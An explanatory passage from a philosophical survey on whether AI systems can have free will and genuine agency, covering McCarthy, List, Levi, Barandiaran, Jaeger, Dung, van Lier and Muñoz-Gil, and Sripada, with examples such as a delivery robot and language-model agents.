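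*The Disutility of Indeterminism* makes a similar criticism of Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell, who also defend libertarian free will. It accepts that they have useful arguments against the objection that undetermined choices are a matter of luck, but argues that they have not shown that an open future makes agents more responsible. On their own view, chance at small scales has to be constrained before an agent can have control at larger scales.

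### Chance only in what comes to mind

Another option is to confine chance to one part of deliberation. In *Indeterminist Free Will*, McCall and Lowe answer the replay argument by specifying more precisely where indeterminism occurs in decision-making. They draw partly on a two-stage model that Dennett, himself a compatibilist, suggested in 1978. First, a partly undetermined process brings considerations to mind, and the agent discards those that seem irrelevant. Then the agent reasons from the rest to a decision.

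Suppose the lift is now reliable and faster than the west door, but the robot thinks of the lift only 80% of the time. It always thinks of the west door, and it always takes the fastest route it has thought of. In replays it would take the lift 80% of the time, so chance still determines which route it takes. But its choice always fits what it has considered, unlike that of the robot with projective simulation, which sometimes takes the lift just after recalling a breakdown. Briegel says his proposal might formally count as a two-stage model, although in projective simulation chance affects every step up to the action.

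Dennett didn't think the first stage needed true chance. In 1984 he compared two lotteries. In one, the organisers draw the winning ticket after selling all the tickets. In the other, they draw it beforehand and lock it in a safe. Both are fair, because every ticket has the same chance of winning. Similarly, he argued, someone whose random draws were all made before her birth and handed out as needed would be no worse off than someone whose draws happened on the spot.

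The comparison works if all an agent needs from chance is variety. But a libertarian requires that the decision was not settled before the agent existed, and draws sealed in a safe beforehand don't meet that requirement. She also has to explain why an undetermined draw in the agent's head is any more the agent's doing than one in the safe.

### Choosing in a deterministic world

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that a determined machine could make choices without any chance, real or simulated. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides choosing into two parts. The first works out the available actions and what each would lead to. The second picks the action with the preferred result and carries it out. If Result(*a*, *s*) is the situation that follows from doing *a* in situation *s*, an agent with two options follows the rule

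Choose(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if the agent prefers Result(*a*₁, *s*) to Result(*a*₂, *s*), and *a*₂ otherwise

McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who always prefers to be richer. One action would leave him with two million dollars and the other with one million. The statements about these results leave open which of the two futures will happen. Together with John's preference and the rule for choosing, they imply that he takes the first action. So John uses an indeterministic theory of his options inside a deterministic process. McCarthy suggests that people feel free because they can observe the stage at which they identify their options.

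On this account, the delivery robot's original planner has simple free will, but the robot with the enormous table doesn't, although both go to the west door. McCarthy makes the same distinction among chess programs. Most compare the consequences of moves, but Ken Thompson's programs for endgames with five or fewer pieces just look up the move in a table. McCarthy also excludes reflexes, such as blinking to protect an eye, but he counts it as a free choice when someone weighs the danger to their eyes against the advantages and decides whether to walk through some bushes.

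McCarthy doubted that many animals compare consequences, and proposed an experiment with apes. An ape moves a lever left or right, which pushes a prize off a shelf. The prize bounces off six baffles and ends up with the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 arrangements. If the ape trained on 32 arrangements and then succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, he would conclude that it could predict the bounces. Success would be good evidence against simple memorisation, though the ape might have found a short rule that fits all 64 arrangements.

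The computer scientist Gary Drescher drew a similar distinction between situation-action machines, which are reflex agents, and choice machines, which take the action with the best predicted result. He thought a choice machine really does choose, even if it is deterministic.

This gives compatibilists an answer to the worry that deliberation is pointless if its result is already settled. The robot takes the west door because it compared the two routes. If an engineer removed the comparison, thinking the result was inevitable, the robot would stay at the locked door. If determinism is true, the past settled both the comparison and the action, but the action still depended on the comparison.

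Critics will object that the options exist only in the machine's theory, because it could actually do only one thing. McCarthy's account doesn't refute this. It describes what a deterministic agent does when it chooses, and leaves his opponents to say what is missing. In an earlier note, McCarthy (2000) also wrote that some agents have more free will than others, or different kinds of it.

### Possibilities at a higher level

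The philosopher Christian List thinks that free will requires alternative possibilities and that a deterministic machine can have them. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2024) sets out three conditions for free will. The system must act on goals and on states such as beliefs and desires. It must sometimes have more than one course of action open to it. Its beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does, so that with a different intention it would have acted differently.

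Whether the robot with the toy generator meets his second condition depends on the level of description. A higher-level description of its beliefs, goals and memories leaves out the last number the generator produced, so on that description the robot might take the lift or the west door. If the description includes the number, only one of these is possible. List holds that higher-level possibility is the kind that matters for free will, because we explain what agents do at that level. His *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* argues similarly that people could have free will even if the fundamental laws of physics are deterministic.

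A rough description can make almost any outcome look open, including the fall of a die. List can exclude the die because it has no beliefs or goals. The original planner is a harder case because it uses no random numbers. Once we know its beliefs and goals, we know that it will take the west door, so it seems to have no alternative even at that level.

List would probably answer that predictable agents still choose. His friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he could order something else. He also argues that explaining an action as a choice assumes that the agent had options. This is plausible, but then the options are the actions the agent evaluates, as in McCarthy's account, and openness at the higher level no longer explains why the agent has them.

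List and McCarthy disagree about chess programs. List denies them free will because a rule that maps each position to the next explains their moves just as well, without mentioning choice. He thinks we should attribute free will only when doing so gives a better explanation than the alternatives, as it often does for people. The same applies to an AI system that is too complicated for us to explain in any other way. Whether a system has free will then depends partly on how good we are at explaining things. List replies that the need for such an explanation can be evidence of a real capacity without being what the capacity consists in. But a chess program's search is already a fact about its code, and McCarthy's approach has the advantage that we examine the search directly.

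In 2025, the Finnish philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela applied the three conditions to two agents based on large language models: Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and an imaginary military drone. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he concluded that generative AI meets all three. In an interview in ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he said that something has free will in this functional sense if an observer can't understand its behaviour without assuming that it makes free choices. As with the robot with the table, the weakness of testing from the outside is that an observer might need this assumption even for a system that compares nothing.

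*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 critique of List, cites studies in which people attributed free will to robots only if they assumed the robots were conscious. List's definition of free will doesn't require consciousness, so the studies are evidence that it differs from what many people mean by the term. His three conditions may still pick out something important.

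### Not yet knowing what one will do

The epistemic account of deliberation is more modest and makes no claim about free will. On this account, the agent only has to be ignorant of what it will do, and the future doesn't have to be open. Someone wondering what to have for dinner can deliberate even if her choice has been settled since the Big Bang, because she doesn't yet know what it will be.

Not knowing what one will do isn't enough to make deliberation possible. Van Inwagen imagined someone in a room with two doors who knows that one of them is locked, but not which. She doesn't know which door she will leave by, yet she can't sensibly deliberate about it. She can only decide which handle to try first. The philosopher Derk Pereboom therefore added a second condition, that she must believe her deliberation would make the difference to which option she takes. She doesn't meet this condition,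 because she knows that the lock determines which door she can leave by.

The delivery robot's planner meets a simple version of both conditions. Before it finishes comparing routes, nothing in its memory records which one it will take, and the route it takes depends on the comparison. This is true even though the planner may not believe it, since it may have no beliefs about its own planning.

An agent might be able to work out its choice in advance if it had a complete copy of its own code. But a program that predicts whether it will press a button and then does the opposite can never predict its choice correctly, even though it is deterministic. An outsider with a faster computer could predict that choice perfectly, as long as she didn't tell the program her prediction.

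### Can a deliberator predict its own choice?

The philosopher Isaac Levi went further and held that deliberation "crowds out" prediction. In his view, someone deciding between options cannot coherently assign probabilities to her own choice. In one of his arguments, a woman knows what she values and is certain that she will choose rationally, so she can work out that she won't take any of the worse options. If she is certain of this, only the best options are real possibilities for her, and her standards for choosing well have nothing left to rule out.

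Another argument uses a standard way to measure someone's confidence, which is to find the price she considers fair for a bet that pays 1 dollar if she is right. Suppose the woman says there is a 30% chance that she will take the lift, so she should consider 30 cents fair. But if someone sells her the bet for 30 cents, she can guarantee a profit of 70 cents by taking the lift. The price no longer measures how likely she thought she was to take the lift, because buying the bet gave her a new reason to take it.

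Alan Hájek replied in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that rational agents can assign probabilities to their options while they are deliberating. The betting argument seems to show only that bets are a poor way to measure these probabilities. People have reasonable opinions about many things they can affect, such as whether they will be on time tomorrow. Levi's first argument is stronger, but it depends on the agent being certain of what she will do. A woman who is 90% confident that she will take the west door still has a reason to check the lift, since she might find that she was wrong.

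Game-playing programs support Hájek here. MuZero's network for proposing moves learns from the program's searches, so in effect it learns to predict what the search will choose. Before a search, it might give one move a probability of 0.7, another 0.2 and a third 0.1. These predictions help the program deliberate by directing more of the search to moves with a high probability, but the search can still find that the second move is best. If the network gave a move a probability of exactly zero, the search might never examine it, which is close to what Levi feared.

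Certainty causes another problem for a program that reasons about its own code. Suppose the program proves that it will take the west door instead of the lift. In standard logic, a conditional with a false first half is true, so the program can also prove "if I take the lift, I will lose the parcel", whether or not the lift is safe. If it relies on such conditionals to choose, it may reject the better option because it has proved that it won't take that option. Researchers call this the five-and-ten problem, after a version in which a program takes five dollars when it could have taken ten.

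One proposed remedy is to make the program take any action that it proves it won't take. The program is still completely deterministic, but if its reasoning is consistent, it can never prove in advance that it will rule out any of its options.

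## Whether an agent's goals must be its own

The delivery robot chooses between the west door and the lift, but it never chose to deliver parcels. An engineer gave it that task and decided how much weight it gives to lateness. If a parcel never arrives, the recipient will be annoyed and the engineer may lose a contract, but nothing bad happens to the robot. Giving the robot a longer search or a source of true randomness would not change this. Many philosophers therefore deny that such a robot is a genuine agent, however well it deliberates.

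The objection is that somebody else set the system's goal and that success or failure makes no difference to the system. Either claim can be true without the other. A conscript digging a trench under fire has a goal that an officer set, but he also has a great deal at stake. If a program picked its task at random each morning, nobody else would have set that day's goal, but the program would have no more at stake than before.

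### Systems that keep themselves going

The complaint about stakes is central to the organisational theory of agency, which Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set out in *Defining Agency* in 2009. They compared definitions of "agent" from AI, robotics and biology and found a common core: a system does something by itself, in an environment, according to goals or norms. They then asked what each part of this description requires, and arrived at three conditions:

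- *Individuality.* The system itself creates the boundary between it and its surroundings. A table, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them.
- *Interactional asymmetry.* The system is a source of activity and doesn't merely undergo what its surroundings do to it.
- *Normativity.* The system regulates its activity according to norms, such as what it needs in order to survive.

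Their standard example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Its metabolism constantly produces the parts it is made of, including the membrane that separates it from the water. This makes sugar good for the bacterium and certain poisons bad for it, although nobody decided that they should be. The bacterium keeps its metabolism going by swimming towards the sugar and absorbing it.

Asymmetry is hard to define. Barandiaran and colleagues count a bird's gliding as an action, even though the bird gets most of its energy from the wind and steers with slight movements of its wings. On their view, then, an agent need not supply most of the energy for what it does. Nor does a process count as a system's action just because it serves the system's needs. A nurse who changes a drip helps keep a patient alive, but the patient isn't acting.

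The delivery robot seems to come close to the bacterium when it recharges its battery. But recharging doesn't replace a worn wheel, and a robot with a flat battery can stand in the corridor for a month and work perfectly once somebody plugs it in. A bacterium whose metabolism stops normally falls apart. (Laboratories do freeze bacteria and revive them years later, so the contrast isn't perfect.)

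In support of the individuality condition, Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, each observer would need another, and so on without end. They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that an organism's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject". The regress shows that some agents must exist without an observer drawing their boundaries, but not that all must, since people could be agents in their own right and draw the boundaries of others.

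### Goals beyond survival

People pursue many goals that do nothing for their survival, and some that endanger it. The organisational theory accounts for these goals by allowing that things other than a metabolism can maintain themselves. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes a person as a mesh of habits that keeps itself going through action. Someone who identifies as a philosopher works hard to get a sentence right because doing so is part of staying the person she is. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces the development from the first self-maintaining cells to human autonomy.

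This makes the theory more plausible for people, but it could also allow machines to count as agents. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* notes that the three conditions in the 2009 definition don't mention being alive. A machine might qualify if its habits, rather than its body, depended on what it did.

A crude version of this already exists. In the invasion game, the defender with a forgetting rate of 1/10 loses any habit that is no longer rewarded. If its weights are 9 for the correct move and 1 for the other, it makes the correct move 90% of the time. After twenty rounds without a reward, the weight for the correct move has fallen to about 2, and the defender makes that move about 66% of the time. So the defender keeps its habit only by using it successfully. But it would be strange to say that much is at stake for the defender, because the program runs equally well without the habit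 and does nothing to protect it. The theory also requires the system to adjust its behaviour in ways that help it to continue, and the defender doesn't do that.

### The case against language models

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to ChatGPT. They argue that it lacks individuality because people build and maintain it, and because its own activity does nothing to produce it. They also find it hard to say what the agent would be, because the text changes with every word, the network is a fixed set of operations on that text, and the hardware would work the same way for any other program.

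They argue that ChatGPT also lacks norms of its own, because its training reduces an error that engineers have defined, and it is in no danger if it answers badly. They call its behaviour "purpose-structured" because it learned from text that people wrote for a purpose, but they deny that it has purposes itself.

Barandiaran and Almendros are less strict about asymmetry. A language model runs only when prompted, and processing the prompt does not change the network. They compare it with the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and guides himself by notes and photographs. Engineers can give a model the equivalent of his notes, along with planning methods, ways to check its own work, tools, and other models to work with. With these additions, the model's actions affect its later inputs, so it becomes more of a source of its own activity. Barandiaran and Almendros still deny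 that it is an agent, because it has neither individuality nor norms of its own.

Some of their supporting evidence now looks weak. They write that a model never notices a mistake unless somebody prompts it, but reasoning models sometimes change their approach partway through a problem. They also doubt that models take future words into account, but Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme before it writes the line. These corrections don't refute their main argument, because a model that caught every mistake would still be applying a standard it got from training, and it would lose nothing by failing.

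That argument depends on an embodied view of the mind, in which thinking grows out of a living body's interaction with its surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that under the rival computational view, which explains the mind as reasoning over representations of the world, it is hard to deny that language models are agents.

### Jaeger's argument from mimicry

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, goes further and argues that no algorithm will become an agent, even inside a robot. His argument runs roughly as follows:

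1. An agent in the biological sense can set its own goals.
2. Organisms can do this because they manufacture themselves. Their most basic goal is to go on doing so, and nobody gave it to them.
3. People supply an algorithm's instructions, objectives, data and computing environment.
4. This is true even when the training seems open-ended, since a language model still has the task of continuing text.
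5. So an algorithm acts on behalf of someone else or doesn't act at all.

The last step is less damaging than it sounds, because a lawyer also acts on behalf of her client and is still an agent. Jaeger could answer that she took the case for reasons of her own, such as her fee or her sense of justice, and that an algorithm has no such reasons. But that answer depends on the claim that a system's goals are its own only if they come from self-manufacture. Jaeger supports this claim well for bacteria, but for machines he mostly infers it from the fact that they don't manufacture themselves.

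Jaeger adds two more differences between organisms and algorithms. In an organism, the parts that carry information are inseparable from the physical parts, whereas engineers design computers so that the same software can run on different hardware. Organisms also live in what he calls a large world, where information is scarce and misleading and problems are rarely clearly defined, while an algorithm lives in a small world of well-defined data. He concludes that algorithms can't handle ambiguous problems or create new ways to represent knowledge, and he predicts that any artificial general intelligence will come out of a biological laboratory.

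These are claims about what machines can do, so evidence can count against them, and some now does. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra worked out what counted as winning without instructions and made up its own notation for what it had learned, which seems to be a new representation. Jaeger could reply that games with fixed rules are a small world too. But Astra still had to find out which features of a game mattered, whereas Jaeger held in 2023 that everything and nothing is relevant to an algorithm.

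### Who set the animals' goals?

A common reply to the objection that an artificial agent's goals come from its designer is that animals didn't choose their basic drives either. A cat's hunger comes from evolution, just as a robot's task comes from an engineer. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accept this comparison and hold that every autonomous system starts with goals from a designer, who may be a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature.

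One could object that evolution has no intentions, while an engineer wants something from her robot and can change its task. This difference matters to whether the engineer dominates the robot, but less to whether the robot is an agent, since a person with a domineering employer is still an agent.

Organisational theorists have a better answer, which is that it doesn't matter who set the goal. A bacterium needs sugar because of how it works now, and it would still need sugar if lightning had assembled it a minute ago. So the comparison with evolution counters the objection about where an agent's goals come from, but not the objection about whether the agent has anything at stake.

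But organisms also do things that kill them. Jaeger explains most cases of animal self-sacrifice by the benefit to offspring or other relatives. This explanation is sound, but it means that some of an animal's goals serve its lineage and not the animal. If a bird that risks death to defend her nest is pursuing her own goal, then a goal can belong to a system without helping that system survive. The theorists could reply that the bird's habits make up an identity of their own, but a bird defending a nest for the first time has no such habit to maintain.

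Another reply is that learning can supply a standard of success without anything being at stake. On Butlin's theory, a reinforcement learner's outputs acquire functions through training, so a program that opens the door to an empty back room has failed by the standard of its own learning. No observer has to add that standard. But a designer chose the reward, so this reply will satisfy only someone who already accepts that an agent's goals can come from someone else.

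### Dung's five dimensions

Dung avoids a single test for agency. A system can score high on some of his five dimensions and low on others.

A system has minimal *goal-directedness* if it seeks or maintains certain states in many situations, so that describing it as having goals helps to predict or understand it. High goal-directedness requires it to choose by the predicted value of outcomes. A system has minimal *autonomy* if it starts to act without a prompt, and more autonomy as it relies more on learning and less on built-in knowledge. *Efficacy* is low when people supervise and correct the system, and high when it can change the physical world without help. *Planning* requires a learned sensitivity to how one step makes another possible, and it increases with how far ahead the system can plan. *Intentionality* means acting for reasons, which Dung ties to having beliefs and being able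 to reflect on one's reasons.

Dung discusses chess programs and ChatGPT without tools. Applying his criteria more widely gives roughly these profiles:

| | Thermostat | Hand-written chess program | Language-model agent with tools and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Borderline: keeps one state steady | High: compares the positions its moves lead to | At least minimal, and high when it compares outcomes |
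| Autonomy | Minimal: needs no prompt, learns nothing | Little: waits for a game, learns nothing | Mixed: usually needs a first instruction, but relies heavily on learning |
| Efficacy | High, for one narrow task | Low: acts only on a virtual board | Low to high, depending on its tools and supervision |
| Planning | None | None, strictly: it looks ahead but didn't learn to | Considerable in some tasks |
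| Intentionality | None | None | Disputed |

Intentionality is disputed in the last column because a language model can write down its reasons and criticise them, but those reasons may not have produced its action.

Some of these results are odd. A chess program that searches ten moves ahead gets no score for planning because a programmer wrote the search, while a program that learned to look two moves ahead would get one. Dung adds the learning requirement because he thinks planning contributes to agency only if it is flexible, but that makes "planning" a misleading name. The thermostat also scores higher on efficacy than a language-model agent whose every action needs a person's approval, which seems less of a problem because the thermostat does heat the room by itself.

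The profiles rarely produce an overall ranking. According to Dung, one system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The chess program scores higher than the thermostat on goal-directedness but lower on efficacy, so neither has more agency overall.

None of Dung's five dimensions measures whether anything is at stake for the system. Dung wants an account that allows agency to have different origins and consist of different materials, partly because a definition that excluded all machines couldn't describe how machines differ from each other. This is a good reason to have such a classification, but it isn't evidence against the organisational theory, which also allows different materials and requires only a certain kind of organisation. Dung leaves open whether his dimensions describe the real nature of agency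 or are simply useful.

### Goals that grow out of a history

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that degrees of agency aren't enough, because people treat agents differently from machines and need to know where the line between them is. They say an agent is something that things can be "up to". For example, it can be up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair.

On their account, three factors shape what is up to an agent. Its *accessible history* is what it has learned and achieved as an individual and can still draw on. Its *adaptive repertoire* is the set of ways it can act, which it can extend. The third factor is its *environment*. All three influence its actions and goals, which in turn change them. A capuchin monkey, for example, starts with the goal of finding food and learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone. It may then form the new goal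 of cracking open whatever it comes across, and what it finds inside changes what it tries next.

The lever program does not meet this threshold. Its two stored numbers are a history of sorts, but it can only pull one of two levers, and it forms no new goals.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that the language models of 2024 weren't agents either, but they found what these models lacked in two systems from 2023. In one, by Park and colleagues, language models control the inhabitants of a simulated town. Each inhabitant starts with a paragraph about its character, keeps a record of what happens to it, retrieves the relevant parts before acting, and occasionally summarises them in a statement such as "I like music". The researchers told one inhabitant, Isabella, to organise a Valentine's party. She invited nine others, three of whom invited more, and those who accepted changed their plans for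 the day.

The other system is Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues built around GPT-4. It can search the web, read technical documents, run programs and control laboratory equipment, and it has carried out real chemical reactions after a single instruction. But it has only these four tools, and once an experiment is over, it retains nothing from it.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose combining the two. The system would start with a short text stating its role and basic goals, keep a lasting record of its experiences, and act on the real world through tools. It would also learn new uses for those tools or write new tools. They think such a system should count as a potential agent, and expected that one might soon exist. Astra meets part of the description, since it kept notes and wrote its own programs to search for routes, but this doesn't show that it formed new goals.

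It is hard to say what makes a goal new. When the delivery robot finds the east door locked, it adopts the goal of reaching the west door, but only as a step towards delivering the parcel. The guests' plans to attend the party may likewise be a way of acting out the friendly characters that the researchers gave them. One could test for a new goal by removing the old one. If deliveries stopped and the robot still went to the west door, it might be acting out of habit. If somebody then blocked its usual route and it found another, reaching the west door would be its goal. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil don't propose such a test, but their threshold seems to need one.

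### Agency without responsibility

Even a system with goals of its own might not deserve praise or blame. Sripada argues that no reinforcement learner deserves either. His argument concerns the reward function, the rule that determines how much reward each outcome brings, and doesn't rely on determinism.

An agent whose reward function gives 10 for cheese and nothing for grapes may end up with grapes by accident, or because it is wrong about where they are. But if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it will always choose cheese. If the cheese were something bad and the grapes something good, the agent could not knowingly and competently do the good thing.

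It can't learn to want the good thing either, because its learning consists of getting better at earning the rewards it already has. Sripada concludes that, intuitively, the agent isn't morally responsible for the bad things it does. He considers several ways to rescue its responsibility:

- *Add chance.* The agent could sometimes take the action it values less, but this only makes it less predictable.
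- *Let it learn its reward function.* It would need a higher-order reward function to choose between the candidates, and somebody or something must have fixed that one.
- *Reward it for doing whatever morality requires.* Another agent might start with a reward for doing whatever its selfish interests require. It could work out what is moral and remain unmoved.
- *Compare it with someone who learns from evidence.* People who start with different opinions can reach the same conclusion given enough evidence, so perhaps different reward functions would converge too. Sripada answers that opinions correspond to an agent's estimates of value, which do change. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which opinions improve, and that stays fixed.

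These answers are persuasive about what such an agent can learn. The inference from what it can learn to whether it is responsible is weaker, because it rests on an intuition that many compatibilists don't share. They would blame a cruel man because his cruelty expresses what he cares about, whether or not he could have learned to care about something else. Punishment could still be useful too, since a reinforcement learner that loses reward for an action becomes less likely to repeat it.

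Sripada allows that new things can become rewarding. A boy who enjoys being with his father and friends may become attached to the Detroit Lions, the football team they watch together. In Sripada's view, this attachment depends on innate tendencies that the boy didn't choose. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil could accept this and still call the boy's support for the team a new goal, because they require only that it come from his individual history. So a system could meet their threshold for agency but not Sripada's threshold for responsibility, which people also fail to meet if they are reinforcement learners.

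### Which disagreements are about the word

Barandiaran counts the bacterium as an agent but would not count the system that van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would count their system but not the bacterium, because the bacterium's reactions seem to depend on what kind of organism it is and not on what it has learned as an individual. The two sides could disagree in this way even if both are right about how bacteria and language models work.

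Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, describes a method that explains how this happens, in which researchers pick clear cases of agents, study what is inside them, and generalise. Organisational theorists start from living cells, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil start from humans and higher animals, so they arrive at different requirements. Wong warns that this method can exclude unfamiliar designs without a good reason. Judging by behaviour alone risks counting too many things as agents, since people readily see agency even in geometric shapes that move around a screen.

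Much of the dispute over whether a language-model agent is genuinely an agent is therefore about which clear cases should define the word. The choice isn't arbitrary. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, criticises the philosopher Luciano Floridi for using "agent" so broadly that an earthquake qualifies. If the word is used that broadly, calling something an agent only means that it causes something.

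Other disagreements are about facts. Researchers can find out whether a system's activity helps to maintain it, whether the system keeps pursuing a goal after the original reason for it has gone, and whether people learn in the way Sripada describes. Jaeger's claim that algorithms can't cope with badly defined problems is also factual. To investigate whether having something at stake makes a system more flexible, engineers could build similar robots with and without a need to maintain themselves.

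Calling a system an agent doesn't settle whether it deserves blame or trust, which is a moral question. A cat is an agent on all these accounts. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil point out that people stop leaving mugs on tables if their cat likes to knock things off.
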